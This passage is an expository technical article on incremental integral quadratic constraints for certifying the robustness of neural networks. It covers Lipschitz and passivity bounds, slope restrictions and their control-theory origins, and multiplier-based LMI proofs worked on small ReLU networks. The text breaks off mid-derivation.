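# Incremental integral quadratic constraints as robustness specifications for neural networks

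## What an incremental integral quadratic constraint says

An incremental integral quadratic constraint (incremental IQC) is an inequality that limits how much a system's output can change when its input changes. Control engineers have long used integral quadratic constraints to prove that feedback loops stay stable, and researchers now use the incremental kind to state and prove that a neural network is robust. Small changes to a network's input can produce large changes in its output, and Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, point out that this also happens in networks with memory and in policies that control machines. Tests on sample inputs find some of these cases, while a proved inequality covers every input, or every input in a stated region.

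Suppose a network reads a sensor ten times a second and returns a motor command each time. If we run it twice, adding a little noise to the sensor readings the second time, how far apart can the two sequences of commands get? A useful bound must hold for every sensor record and every noise signal. It must also apply to runs with no fixed end and account for the network's memory, since a disturbance now may affect the output much later.

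### The definition

The inputs form a sequence u = (u₀, u₁, u₂, …), where each uₜ is a vector of m numbers, and the outputs form a sequence y of vectors with p numbers each. The system has an internal state, its memory, which starts at a. A second run has the input sequence v and the initial state b. Δuₜ is the difference between the two runs' inputs at time t, and Δyₜ is the difference between their outputs.

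The ℓ2 norm of a sequence is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an infinite sequence this sum can be infinite, as it is for a constant sensor error of 0.1. The definition therefore uses the norm truncated at time T, written ‖u‖_T, which includes only the terms from time 0 to T and is always finite.

The constraint also uses a quadratic form. For a symmetric matrix M and a vector z, this is the number zᵀMz, a weighted sum of the squares and pairwise products of the entries of z. M is positive semidefinite if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z, and negative semidefinite if zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every z.

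In the definition that Revay and colleagues give, a system satisfies the incremental IQC defined by (Q, S, R) if, for every two input sequences, every two initial states and every stopping time T,

Σ (t = 0 to T) [ ΔyₜᵀQΔyₜ + 2ΔuₜᵀSΔyₜ + ΔuₜᵀRΔuₜ ] ≥ −d(a, b).

Here Q is negative semidefinite, R is symmetric, and d is a non-negative function that equals zero when a = b. The left side is a running total that must not fall below −d(a, b). Output differences can only lower the total through the first term, because Q is negative semidefinite. Input differences raise it through the third term if R is positive. The middle term can raise or lower it, depending on how the two differences line up. For example, with Q = −I/γ, S = 0 and R = γI, two runs from the same initial state must satisfy ‖Δy‖_T ≤ γ‖Δu‖_T, which is a Lipschitz bound of γ. Other choices of the matrices give other properties.

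### Differences instead of sizes

An ordinary gain bound limits an operator's gain, which Megretski and Rantzer (1995) define in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all non-zero inputs. Such a bound is useful for showing that the signals in a loop stay bounded, but it gives very little information about sensitivity to small changes.

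The function f(u) = u·sin(u) has a gain of exactly 1, since the sine lies between −1 and 1 and therefore |f(u)| ≤ |u| everywhere. But its slope, sin(u) + u·cos(u), equals 2πk at u = 2πk, so it grows without limit. Between u = 2πk and u = 2πk + π/2, the function goes from 0 to 2πk + π/2, so the output difference is 4k + 1 times the input difference. At k = 100, an input change of about 1.57 changes the output by about 630. The ratio 4k + 1 exceeds any given γ when k is large enough, so f has no finite Lipschitz bound.

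Conversely, a Lipschitz bound γ implies the ordinary bound |f(u)| ≤ γ|u| if f(0) = 0, as setting v = 0 shows. If f(0) is not zero, which is normal for a network with bias terms, the ordinary bound fails at u = 0. The incremental bound is unaffected because a constant added to the output cancels in the difference f(u) − f(v). *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) defines both kinds of constraint, and its ordinary quadratic constraint is the incremental one with the second point omitted.

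### Sums over time, and every stopping time

The definition sums over time so that it can compare an input difference with its delayed effects, as a small system with memory shows. Let the state follow xₜ₊₁ = ½xₜ + uₜ, and let the output be the state, yₜ = xₜ. Suppose two runs start from the same state, and their inputs differ by 1 at time 0 and agree afterwards. The outputs then differ by 1 at time 1, by ½ at time 2, by ¼ at time 3, and so on. At time 1 the outputs differ even though the inputs agree, so no γ can bound the output difference by the input difference at each time step. Over the whole run, however, the squared output differences total 4/3, and the squared input differences total 1.

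Because the inequality pools differences over all time steps, it can permit a large output difference at one step even when the input difference is small at every step. An input difference of 0.1 that lasts for 10,000 steps has ℓ2 norm 10. A Lipschitz bound of 2 then permits an output difference of norm 20, all of which could occur in one step. The outputs of the small system above would stay within 0.2 of each other, but the inequality alone does not guarantee this.

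The constraint must hold for every T because a controller may stop at any moment, and the guarantee should hold at that moment. Megretski and Rantzer call a constraint of this sort hard. A soft constraint only has to hold for the total over infinite time, so a system can violate it for a while and make up the difference later. Their stability theorem accepts soft constraints too, under the mild assumption that the feedback loop has well-defined solutions when its troublesome component is scaled by any factor from 0 to 1. Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, examine how constraints over infinite time can yield bounds that hold uniformly over all finite times.

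The distinction doesn't matter for the incremental IQC above, because of the sign of Q. For any T, if the second input is changed to match the first after T, the outputs up to T stay the same because they don't depend on later inputs. After T the input difference is zero, so only the terms ΔyₜᵀQΔyₜ remain, and these are never positive. The infinite total is therefore no larger than the sum up to T, so if the total is at least −d(a, b), the sum up to T is too. This argument fails for more general constraints, in which a filter with memory processes the signals before they enter the quadratic form. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) uses constraints of that type and requires in the definition that they hold for every stopping time.

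### Different starting points

If both runs receive identical inputs but start from different states, their outputs will usually still differ, and a constraint without slack would fail at once if Q is negative definite. The term d(a, b) provides that slack. When Δu = 0, the inequality limits the sum of −ΔyₜᵀQΔyₜ to at most d(a, b), however long the runs last. When a = b, d is zero because every output difference must come from the inputs.

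In practice d usually comes from a storage function. In the standard definition, which van der Schaft (2017), in *L2-Gain and Passivity Techniques in Nonlinear Control*, sets out, this is a non-negative function of the state whose growth a "supply rate" (some function of input and output) limits. The incremental version in *Nonlinear Tracking and Rejection using Linear Parameter-Varying Control* (2021) takes a pair of states and is zero when they coincide. For the small system, V = Δx² works. A line of algebra gives

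Δxₜ₊₁² − Δxₜ² = 2Δuₜ² − ½Δyₜ² − (½Δxₜ − Δuₜ)².

The last square can only lower the right side, so V rises at each step by at most 2Δuₜ² − ½Δyₜ², which is the expression in the IQC for γ = 2. When we sum over the steps from 0 to T, the left side telescopes to the final value of V minus its initial value. The initial value is (a − b)² and the final value is not negative, so the sum of the expression is at least −(a − b)². The single-step bound therefore proves the incremental IQC with d(a, b) = (a − b)² for all inputs and all T.

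Finding such a V is the hard part. We can try V = pΔx² with unknown p and a target bound γ. The step inequality then holds exactly when the 2×2 matrix with ¾p − 1/γ and γ − p on its diagonal and −p/2 off the diagonal is positive semidefinite. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix whose entries depend affinely on the unknowns to be semidefinite. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, checks such conditions by computer, but this one can be solved by hand. At γ = 2 only p = 1 works, and below 2 no p does. The bound of 2 is exact, since a constant input difference of 1 eventually produces an output difference of 2. For a large network, we shouldn't expect the certified bound to be exact, and it can be well above the true one.

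Contraction is a related property of the internal state, not the output. A system is contracting if two runs with the same input and different initial states approach each other exponentially, meaning |xₜᵃ − xₜᵇ| ≤ Kαᵗ|a − b| for some K > 0 and some α below 1. The small system has K = 1 and α = ½. In *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl*, a software package for networks with built-in constraints, Barbara, Revay and colleagues (2023) describe this as the system forgetting its initial conditions. Contraction alone sets no useful limit on sensitivity to inputs. Multiplying the output of the small system by 1,000 leaves its contraction unchanged but raises its Lipschitz bound from 2 to 2,000. A storage function can connect the two properties. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) derives incremental stability from a (Q, S, R) inequality on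 infinitesimally close runs, if the quadratic expression meets a further sign condition.

### Networks without memory

An ordinary feedforward network computes y = f(u) from the current input alone. It has no state, so the slack disappears, and the whole sum reduces to one inequality for every pair of input vectors u and v:

ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu ≥ 0.

Setting T = 0 in the definition gives this inequality for an arbitrary pair. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every pair, each term of the sum is non-negative, so the sum is non-negative for any sequences and any T.

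*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) uses this form but restricts the two inputs to a chosen region instead of the whole space. The local version covers fewer pairs of inputs, but its bound can be much smaller, and it is often the relevant one for a classifier. The paper gives the standard use, which is to certify that small perturbations cannot change the label. If the winning class's score is at least 2 above every other and the Lipschitz bound near the input is 5, then no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below 2/(5√2), about 0.28, can change the label, as long as the perturbed input stays inside the region.

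The same inequality applies to a single neuron. An activation function φ is slope-restricted if its slope between any two points lies in a fixed interval [α, β], which is the same as

(Δφ − αΔx)(βΔx − Δφ) ≥ 0 for every pair of points.

For the ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, the slope interval is [0, 1]. No finite interval contains all the slopes of u·sin(u). Slope restriction lets a prover work without knowing a network's activation functions exactly. Hashemi and colleagues replace each neuron with its quadratic inequality, weight the inequalities with non-negative multipliers, add them up, and use an LMI to check whether the desired constraint on the whole network follows.

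### Origins in control theory

Replacing a difficult component with an inequality is much older than deep learning. Fetzer (2017), in *From classical absolute stability tests towards a comprehensive robustness analysis*, traces it to a problem that Lurye and Postnikov posed. They connected a linear system in feedback with a nonlinear function φ, assuming little more than φ(x)(βx − φ(x)) ≥ 0, which means that the graph of φ lies between the horizontal axis and a line of slope β. They asked which linear systems make the feedback loop stable for every such φ. The slope restriction with α = 0 reduces to this sector condition when the second point is the origin and φ(0) = 0. The recurrent equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues have the same layout, with a layer of activation functions in place of φ.

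Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, dropped the assumption that any part of the loop is linear and derived stability conditions from loop gain, conicity and positivity. The best known of these results is that a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below one. Zames wanted conditions for "boundedness and continuity" of feedback systems. Continuity concerns how a system responds to two nearby inputs, not just how large its signals are, so incremental behavior was a concern from early on.

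Jan Willems added the internal view in 1972 with his theory of dissipative systems, which introduced the storage function. In a later paper, *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, he calls a system dissipative with respect to a supply rate if a non-negative storage exists that satisfies the dissipation inequality. Yakubovich used integral quadratic constraints under that name in the 1970s, and Megretski and Rantzer credit him with the original idea. Their own contribution, published in journal form in Megretski and Rantzer (1997), was a single stability theorem that covers the gain and passivity arguments as special cases and turns the search for a proof into an LMI.

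One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the choice of inequality. They take a linear system in feedback with a saturation, a component that clips its input at ±1, and ask how large the feedback gain k may be. The simplest constraint on the saturation proves stability for k up to about 8.12. A richer family of constraints, due to Popov, extends this to 8.90, and a still richer one, due to Zames and Falb, proves stability for every positive k. The system is the same in all three cases, so the first two limits came from the description of the saturation, not from the loop. Certificates for neural networks have the same problem, since a poor bound may be due to either a crude proof or a fragile network.

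Incremental versions extend the constraints in that framework from one input and its output to two inputs and their outputs. Hashemi and colleagues say that Açıkmeşe and Corless (2011) inspired their definition for memoryless functions. Revay and colleagues use a form with sums, initial states and matrices (Q, S, R), which extends the idea to networks with memory. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses a network in a feedback loop with an uncertain component. It describes the network by a static incremental constraint and the uncertain component by a "ρ-hard" one, which weights the terms of the sum exponentially in time.

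### Kinds of evidence

Claims about neural networks and incremental IQCs are supported by theorems, computed certificates, attacks and training experiments. A theorem covers every network that meets its assumptions, even untrained ones, but it does not establish whether a useful network with a small γ exists for a given task. A computed certificate gives an upper bound on one network's sensitivity. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for feedforward networks, as Revay and colleagues note, so the gap between the bound and the true constant is often unknown. An attack searches for two close inputs with distant outputs. The ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair it finds is a lower bound on the true constant, and refutes the certificate if it exceeds the certified bound. A failed search does not establish an upper bound. Training experiments test whether a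 network can satisfy a tight constraint and still perform its task well, and their results hold for the tasks, architectures and training budgets tested.

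## Which properties the matrices can encode

For a network with one input, one output and no memory, an incremental IQC restricts the slope k = Δy/Δu between any two points of its graph. Q, S and R are then single numbers q, s and r, and dividing the inequality by Δu² gives qk² + 2sk + r ≥ 0. If q is negative, the allowed slopes form the interval between the two roots, or there are none. If q is zero and s is not, the allowed slopes form a half-line. The values of q, s and r set the endpoints. With several inputs and outputs, direction matters too, because the output difference can point in a different direction from the input difference.

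A linear map with a bias, y = Gu + b, shows both effects. The bias cancels in differences, so Δy = GΔu, and the constraint becomes Δuᵀ(R + SG + GᵀSᵀ + GᵀQG)Δu ≥ 0. This holds for every Δu exactly when

R + SG + GᵀSᵀ + GᵀQG ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. Revay and colleagues require the strict version of this inequality in their robust networks, with the matrix that carries the current input straight to the output in place of G.

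The running example is G = [[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]]. Only two identities are needed, GᵀG = 1.25I and G + Gᵀ = 2I. The first means that G lengthens every difference Δu by a factor of √1.25 ≈ 1.118, and the second means that the inner product of Δu and GΔu always equals |Δu|². G therefore stretches every difference by the same factor and turns it by 26.6°.

| Property | Q | S | R | Slopes allowed (one input, one output) | Best value for G |
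| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz bound γ | −I/γ | 0 | γI | −γ to γ | γ = 1.118 |
| Input passivity ν | 0 | I | −2νI | ν or more | ν = 1 |
| Strict output passivity ρ | −2ρI | I | 0 | 0 to 1/ρ | ρ = 0.8 |
| Slope between α and β | −I | (α+β)I/2 | −αβI | α to β | no single best pair; 0.5 to 1.5 works |
| One-sided Lipschitz bound c | 0 | −I/2 | cI | c or less | c = 1 |

### Lipschitz bounds

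In this case and those below, the two runs start from the same state. The matrices in the first row then give γ‖Δu‖²_T − ‖Δy‖²_T/γ ≥ 0, which is equivalent to the bound ‖Δy‖_T ≤ γ‖Δu‖_T from the previous section. For G, the test matrix is (γ − 1.25/γ)I, which is positive semidefinite when γ ≥ √1.25.

A Lipschitz bound γ limits only the size of output changes relative to input changes. The maps u and −u have the same Lipschitz bound, although the output of −u changes in the opposite direction to its input. A network with constant output satisfies the bound for every positive γ.

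### Passivity

Input passivity controls direction. Substituting Q = 0, S = I and R = −2νI gives 2ΣΔuₜᵀΔyₜ − 2ν‖Δu‖²_T ≥ 0, or

ΣΔuₜᵀΔyₜ ≥ ν‖Δu‖²_T.

For G, the test matrix is (2 − 2ν)I, so ν can be as large as 1. The inner product of Δu and Δy is defined only if they have the same length, so Barbara and colleagues require equal numbers of inputs and outputs. An image classifier with 784 input pixels and 10 output scores therefore can't be passive in this sense.

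In a memoryless network, the inequality must hold for each pair of inputs separately. With ν = 0, it describes a monotone map, for which the angle between the input difference and the output difference never exceeds 90°. A monotone function of one variable never decreases. In higher dimensions, raising one input of a monotone map can still lower an output. For example, raising the first input of the monotone map G by 1 lowers its second output by 0.5.

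When ν is positive, different inputs must give different outputs. If two inputs gave the same output, the inequality ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ν|Δu|² would reduce to 0 ≥ ν|Δu|², so the inputs would have to be equal. If the map is continuous, it also reaches every output, so it has an inverse. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, call this property strong monotonicity and use it to build invertible networks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |Δu||Δy| ≥ ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ν|Δu|², so |Δy| ≥ ν|Δu|, and the inverse has a Lipschitz bound of 1/ν.

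Input passivity sets no upper limit on sensitivity. The function u + u³ has slope 1 or more everywhere, so ν = 1, but its slope grows without limit. Strict output passivity does set a limit. Its matrices give

ΣΔuₜᵀΔyₜ ≥ ρ‖Δy‖²_T,

and Cauchy–Schwarz, applied this time to the whole sum, yields ‖Δy‖_T ≤ ‖Δu‖_T/ρ for runs from the same state. One constraint therefore excludes both movement against the input and a gain above 1/ρ. It allows a constant output, which input passivity with ν > 0 forbids. For G the test matrix is (2 − 2.5ρ)I, so the best ρ is 0.8. The Lipschitz bound this implies is 1/0.8 = 1.25, somewhat worse than the true 1.118, because Cauchy–Schwarz is exact only when the two differences are parallel and G turns every difference.

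Inverting a map swaps the two kinds of passivity. The inverse of G is [[0.8, −0.4], [0.4, 0.8]], for which ν = 0.8 and ρ = 1.

A composition of passive layers need not be passive, as Wang and colleagues point out. A chain of two layers with Lipschitz bounds γ₁ and γ₂ has the bound γ₁γ₂, but a chain of two strongly monotone layers may not be monotone. Applying G repeatedly shows this. Each application turns differences by another 26.6°, and the best ν falls from 1 to 0.75 after two applications, 0.25 after three and −0.44 after four, when the total turn is 106°. The chain does keep a lower bound on sensitivity, since four applications stretch every difference by a factor of 1.5625. To get networks with guaranteed upper and lower bounds, Wang and colleagues therefore compose strongly monotone layers with rotations and reflections, without requiring the whole chain to be monotone.

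### Passivity in systems with memory

The idea comes from physics, where the inner product is often power. Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, use a mass on a damped spring as a case study. Its position x follows mẍ + bẋ + kx = u, with mass m, damping b, stiffness k and applied force u. Their storage function for the difference between two runs is V = ½kΔx² + ½mΔẋ², which has the form of spring energy plus kinetic energy. Differentiating and substituting the equation of motion gives

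dV/dt = Δẋ·Δu − bΔẋ².

The first term is a force difference times a velocity difference, and the second can only reduce the storage. If we replace the sum with an integral, the system is strictly output passive with ρ = b when velocity is the output. This property fails when position is the output, because a mass driven above its natural frequency is displaced mostly in the direction opposite to the force.

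Luong and Moon warn that discretization need not preserve passivity, so a digital controller that samples this system can lose the property. This happens, for example, when the output at step t depends only on earlier inputs. Once the two outputs differ, we can set the current input difference to −K times the output difference, and a large enough K makes the sum negative. In the small system of the previous section, xₜ₊₁ = ½xₜ + uₜ with yₜ = xₜ, input differences of 1 and then −1 produce output differences of 0 and then 1, so the sum is −1 after two steps. A velocity reading taken just before a new force takes effect has the same delay. A discrete-time passive model therefore needs a direct path from input to output.

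### Slope intervals and one-sided bounds

The slope constraint generalizes the neuron inequality of the previous section to vectors. Expanding (Δy − αΔu)ᵀ(βΔu − Δy) gives

−|Δy|² + (α + β)ΔuᵀΔy − αβ|Δu|²,

from which we read off Q = −I, S = (α+β)I/2 and R = −αβI. Hashemi and colleagues use twice this matrix to describe a single activation function, with α and β as the smallest and largest derivative on the interval in question.

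For a given Δu, the inequality confines Δy to a ball with centre ½(α+β)Δu and radius ½(β−α)|Δu|. Two of the earlier constraints are special cases. Setting α = −γ and β = γ centres the ball at the origin and gives a Lipschitz bound. Setting α = 0 and β = 1/ρ gives strict output passivity.

The test for G reduces to (1 − α)(β − 1) ≥ 0.25. The intervals from 0.5 to 1.5, from 0 to 1.25 and from −1.118 to 1.118 all satisfy it with equality. No interval starting at 1 passes, although G has ν = 1, because the ball must leave room for the sideways part of the movement. Describing two properties with one constraint therefore loses precision. The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 implies only ν = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, while G has a larger ν and a smaller γ.

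It is more precise to state strong monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound separately. The allowed output differences then fill the part of a ball that lies beyond a plane, which Wang and colleagues draw as a half-moon. The angle between Δu and Δy is at most arccos(ν/γ). For G's values this is 26.6°, exactly the angle by which G turns. No single choice of (Q, S, R) describes the half-moon, but a network can satisfy two constraints at once.

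The one-sided Lipschitz bound has Q = 0, S = −I/2 and R = cI, which for a memoryless map gives ΔuᵀΔy ≤ c|Δu|². It only limits growth along the input difference, so it allows a steep decrease in that direction or a large change perpendicular to it. For example, the map [[0, 100], [−100, 0]] satisfies the bound with c = 0 but has a Lipschitz constant of 100. The bound is useful when the network gives the rate of change of a state, dx/dt = f(x). The squared distance between two solutions then changes at the rate 2ΔxᵀΔf ≤ 2c|Δx|², so if c is negative the solutions approach each other exponentially. The function f(x) = −x − x³ satisfies the bound with c = −1, which shows stability that an ordinary Lipschitz bound can't, since f has no finite Lipschitz constant.

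### Scaling and unequal weights

Multiplying Q, S and R by the same positive number does not change the property they encode, because the sum scales by that factor and the slack d can be scaled to match.

Some papers appear to disagree only because they scale the matrices differently. Luong and Moon write passivity with S = ½I, while Revay and colleagues use S = I. Hashemi and colleagues write a Lipschitz bound L with −I on the outputs and L²I on the inputs, which is the first row of the table multiplied by L. The same symbol can also stand for different quantities. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, the certified gain is √γ, so γ = 4 in that paper corresponds to a Lipschitz bound of 2 here.

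Changing the weights of individual channels does change the constraint. With identity matrices, an input error of one metre counts as much as an error of one radian, and switching from metres to millimetres changes the bound. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) defines a Lipschitz property that avoids this by measuring inputs and outputs in weighted norms. In the notation used here, Q = −W_out, S = 0 and R = W_in, where the weights W_in and W_out can be any positive definite matrices. The ordinary bound γ is the case W_in = γ²I, W_out = I. If G's first output matters twice as much as its second, then W_out = diag(4, 1), and the smallest multiple of I that works as W_in is 5I. The bound is then √5 ≈ 2.236, twice the unweighted one, because some input differences move only the first output.

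Some inputs deserve a looser bound than others. Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, build controllers around a network whose input is the gap between a system's measured state and its predicted state. This network is part of a feedback loop, so its gain must stay small for their stability proof to work. When the controller must also follow a reference signal, they feed that signal to the same network. The reference comes from outside the loop, and a large response to it does no harm to stability. They therefore keep Q = −I/γ and S = 0 but set R = diag(γI, ηI), with η much larger than γ. Writing e for the gap and r for the reference, the constraint becomes

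‖Δy‖²_T ≤ γ²‖Δe‖²_T + γη‖Δr‖²_T.

The gain from the gap stays at γ, while the gain from the reference may reach √(γη). With γ = 1 and η = 100, the first gain is 1 and the second may reach 10.

### Weighting by frequency

Constant matrices treat a slow drift and a rapid vibration alike if their ℓ2 norms are equal. A designer may want a controller that follows the drift and ignores the vibration. Revay and colleagues obtain this without changing the network's own constraint, by placing filters around it. They start from a contracting network with a Lipschitz bound γ and choose two stable linear filters, W₁ and W₂, where W₁ also has a stable inverse. The input passes through W₂, then through the network, then through the inverse of W₁. Applying W₁ to the final output recovers what the network itself produced, so the bound on the network becomes

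‖W₁Δy‖_T ≤ γ‖W₂Δu‖_T.

Suppose W₁ leaves its input unchanged and W₂ averages each input with the one before it. Sensor noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 for 10,000 steps has the same norm as the constant difference of 0.1 in the previous section, so a plain Lipschitz bound of 2 again permits an output difference of norm 20. Averaging cancels the noise at every step except the first, where it leaves 0.05, so the norm of the permitted output difference falls to 0.1. A constant error of 0.1 passes through the average almost unchanged, so the model can remain sensitive to it.

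The filtered inequality is one of the more general, filtered constraints from the previous section. It is no longer an incremental IQC with constant (Q, S, R) on the original signals, because W₂ has memory.

### Why Q must be negative semidefinite

The most useful property that the sign condition excludes is a lower bound on sensitivity on its own, |Δy| ≥ μ|Δu|. This bound matters when a network must not map clearly different inputs to nearly the same output. Squaring it gives Q = I, S = 0 and R = −μ²I, and this Q violates the sign condition. G satisfies the bound with μ = 1.118.

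Lower bounds are excluded partly because they do not define a convex set of maps. The maps y = u and y = −u both satisfy |Δy| ≥ |Δu|, but their average, the zero map, does not. When Q is negative semidefinite, the expression in the constraint is concave in Δy, so the average of any two maps that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. Revay and colleagues rely on the same sign condition when they write their robust networks as a convex set.

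The sign of Q also matters for stability. When two runs have identical inputs, ΔyᵀQΔy alone limits the growth of a storage function V, so V cannot increase if Q is negative semidefinite. If Q were positive, the difference between the states could grow whenever the outputs differed, even with identical inputs. Revay and colleagues use Q ⪯ 0 to prove that every network satisfying their robustness condition is also contracting. They also prove that all their contracting networks have a finite Lipschitz bound. A passive network from their class therefore can't behave like u + u³, although the passivity constraint alone would allow it.

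A memoryless network has no state that could become unstable, and Hashemi and colleagues require only that the full matrix be symmetric and indefinite. This condition allows the lower bound |Δy| ≥ μ|Δu|, and they list invertibility among the properties their certificates can capture. When Q ⪯ 0 is required, the usual substitute is input passivity, ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ν|Δu|² with ν > 0. Input passivity implies |Δy| ≥ ν|Δu|, but many maps that satisfy the lower bound are not input passive. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees preserves distances, so it satisfies the bound with μ = 1, but the output difference is always perpendicular to the input difference, so their inner product is zero and no positive ν works. The map y = −u also preserves distances, but its inner product is −|Δu|², so it fails the passivity inequality even with ν = 0.

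### Properties outside the quadratic form

Robustness to small changes in every pixel is usually defined with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry of a vector. If no input changes by more than ε, no output should change by more than κε. For a given Δu, the output differences that satisfy this bound form a box, whereas those that satisfy a quadratic constraint form an ellipsoid, a half-space or another smooth region. With one input and one output, a quadratic constraint can express the ℓ∞ bound exactly, but otherwise no choice of (Q, S, R) is equivalent to it.

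A quadratic constraint can still imply such a bound. For G, the true value of κ is 1.5, reached when both inputs rise together. The plain Lipschitz bound gives 1.118·√2 ≈ 1.58, because a vector of two entries, each at most ε, can have an ℓ2 norm as large as √2·ε. For a 784-pixel image the conversion factor is 28 instead of √2, which matters for attacks that change every pixel slightly.

Better weights remove the loss for G. Applying Q = −diag(1, 0), S = 0 and R = diag(1.5, 0.75) to the first output gives Δy₁² ≤ 1.5Δu₁² + 0.75Δu₂², which is at most 2.25ε², and this proves the exact value of 1.5. But a map with first output 1.5u₂ violates the same constraint, even though it satisfies the ℓ∞ bound just as well. The weights are suited to G's coefficients and do not express the general property.

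The matrices also cannot encode limits on the output itself, because incremental constraints depend on outputs only through their differences. Adding 1,000 to every output leaves those differences unchanged, so the shifted network satisfies the same constraints. One of the control problems that Revay and colleagues study requires a control signal between −5 and 5, and no (Q, S, R) can express that. A Lipschitz bound limits the output only if the output at some input is known. For example, if f(0) = 1 and γ = 2, then |f(u)| ≤ 1 + 2|u|, which keeps the output between −5 and 5 when |u| ≤ 2.

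The matrices also cannot encode correct classification, because they constrain only differences between inputs and between outputs. Swapping the scores for "3" and "8" in a digit classifier does not change the ℓ2 norm of any output difference, so the network keeps its Lipschitz bound but mislabels both digits. A constant network has the best possible bound but gives every image the same label. The previous section's guarantee that the label does not change also relies on a score margin, which comes from running the network on a particular image, not from the constraint.

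## Proofs that a given network satisfies a constraint

For a linear map, an incremental IQC reduces to a condition on one matrix, because Δy = GΔu with the same G for every pair of inputs. A neural network has no fixed G, because each neuron multiplies the change in its input by a slope that depends on which two network inputs we compare. The proofs below therefore check the constraint for all slopes in an interval at once.

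### From one neuron to the whole network

Let v be the number that enters a neuron and w = φ(v) the number that leaves it. If the slopes lie in [0, 1], as they do for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, the slope restriction from the first section becomes

Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0,

which means that Δw lies somewhere between 0 and Δv. For a differentiable activation function, Hashemi and colleagues get the interval from the mean value theorem, since the slope between two points equals the derivative at some point between them. They treat ReLU separately because it has no derivative at zero.

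A network has one such inequality per neuron. We multiply the i-th inequality by 2λᵢ, where the multiplier λᵢ is any non-negative number, and add them all up:

Γ = Σ 2λᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

The weights link these differences to each other. In the first layer Δv = W₀Δu, in the second Δv is W₁ times the Δw of the first, and so on, while the biases cancel. Γ is therefore a quadratic form in one long vector z, which stacks Δu and the Δw of every neuron. The constraint we want to prove has the same form. Since Δy is the last weight matrix times the last layer's Δw,

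F = ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu

is also a quadratic form in z. Let M be the symmetric matrix for which Γ − F = zᵀMz. If M is negative semidefinite, then Γ − F ≤ 0 for every z, so F ≥ Γ ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs, and this is the constraint.

The argument above is the whole proof of Theorem 5 in Hashemi and colleagues. M depends affinely on the multipliers, so we can search for them by solving an LMI. The target appears only in F, so the same procedure works for any Q, S and R. Some entries of the target can also be unknowns, such as a squared Lipschitz bound that we want to minimise.

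The condition M ⪯ 0 is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires Γ ≤ F for every vector z, including many that no pair of inputs can produce. If a solver finds no multipliers, the network may still satisfy the constraint.

### Two networks worked by hand

The function f(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) rises linearly from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The way to bound this constant that takes the least computation is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The first layer contributes a factor of √2 because it copies Δu into two neurons, the ReLUs contribute 1, and the output weights (1, −1) contribute another √2, which gives a bound of 2.

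That would be the right answer if one neuron could have slope 1 while the other had slope −1, but ReLU slopes are never negative. As *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out, the product bound doesn't account for this because it uses only ReLU's Lipschitz constant of 1.

The multiplier proof uses both facts. For a Lipschitz bound L we can take F = L²Δu² − Δy². With L = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1,

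Δu² − Δy² = 2Δw₁(Δu − Δw₁) + 2Δw₂(Δu − Δw₂) + (Δu − Δw₁ − Δw₂)².

Substituting Δy = Δw₁ − Δw₂ and expanding verifies this. The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the neuron inequalities and the third is a square, so the left side is never negative. The LMI gives the exact value. In matrix form, M = −vvᵀ, where v = (1, −1, −1)ᵀ.

The second network is g(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u), which is a complicated way to write g(u) = u. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1. But here the best provable bound is 2, with both multipliers equal to 2:

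4Δu² − Δy² = 4Δw₁(Δu − Δw₁) + 4Δw₂(−Δu − Δw₂) + (2Δu − Δy)² + 2(Δw₁ + Δw₂)².

No other choice of multipliers gives a smaller L. Suppose Δw₁ = Δu and Δw₂ = −Δu. Both neuron inequalities then hold with equality, so Γ = 0 whatever the multipliers are, while Δy = 2Δu. Any valid proof has to allow for this case, so L can't be less than 2.

The case corresponds to both ReLUs being active at once, which never happens in g because u and −u can't both be positive. The proof can't rule it out because the LMI contains the network's weights but not its biases. The function h(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(2 − u) has the same weights as g, but both its ReLUs are active between u = 0 and u = 2, where its slope is 2. A proof that doesn't use the biases applies to both g and h, so it can't give a bound below 2 for either.

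Other targets for g run into the same limit. Treating the two slopes as independent lets the total slope be anything from 0 to 2. The identity

ΔuΔy = Δw₁(Δu − Δw₁) + Δw₂(−Δu − Δw₂) + Δw₁² + Δw₂²

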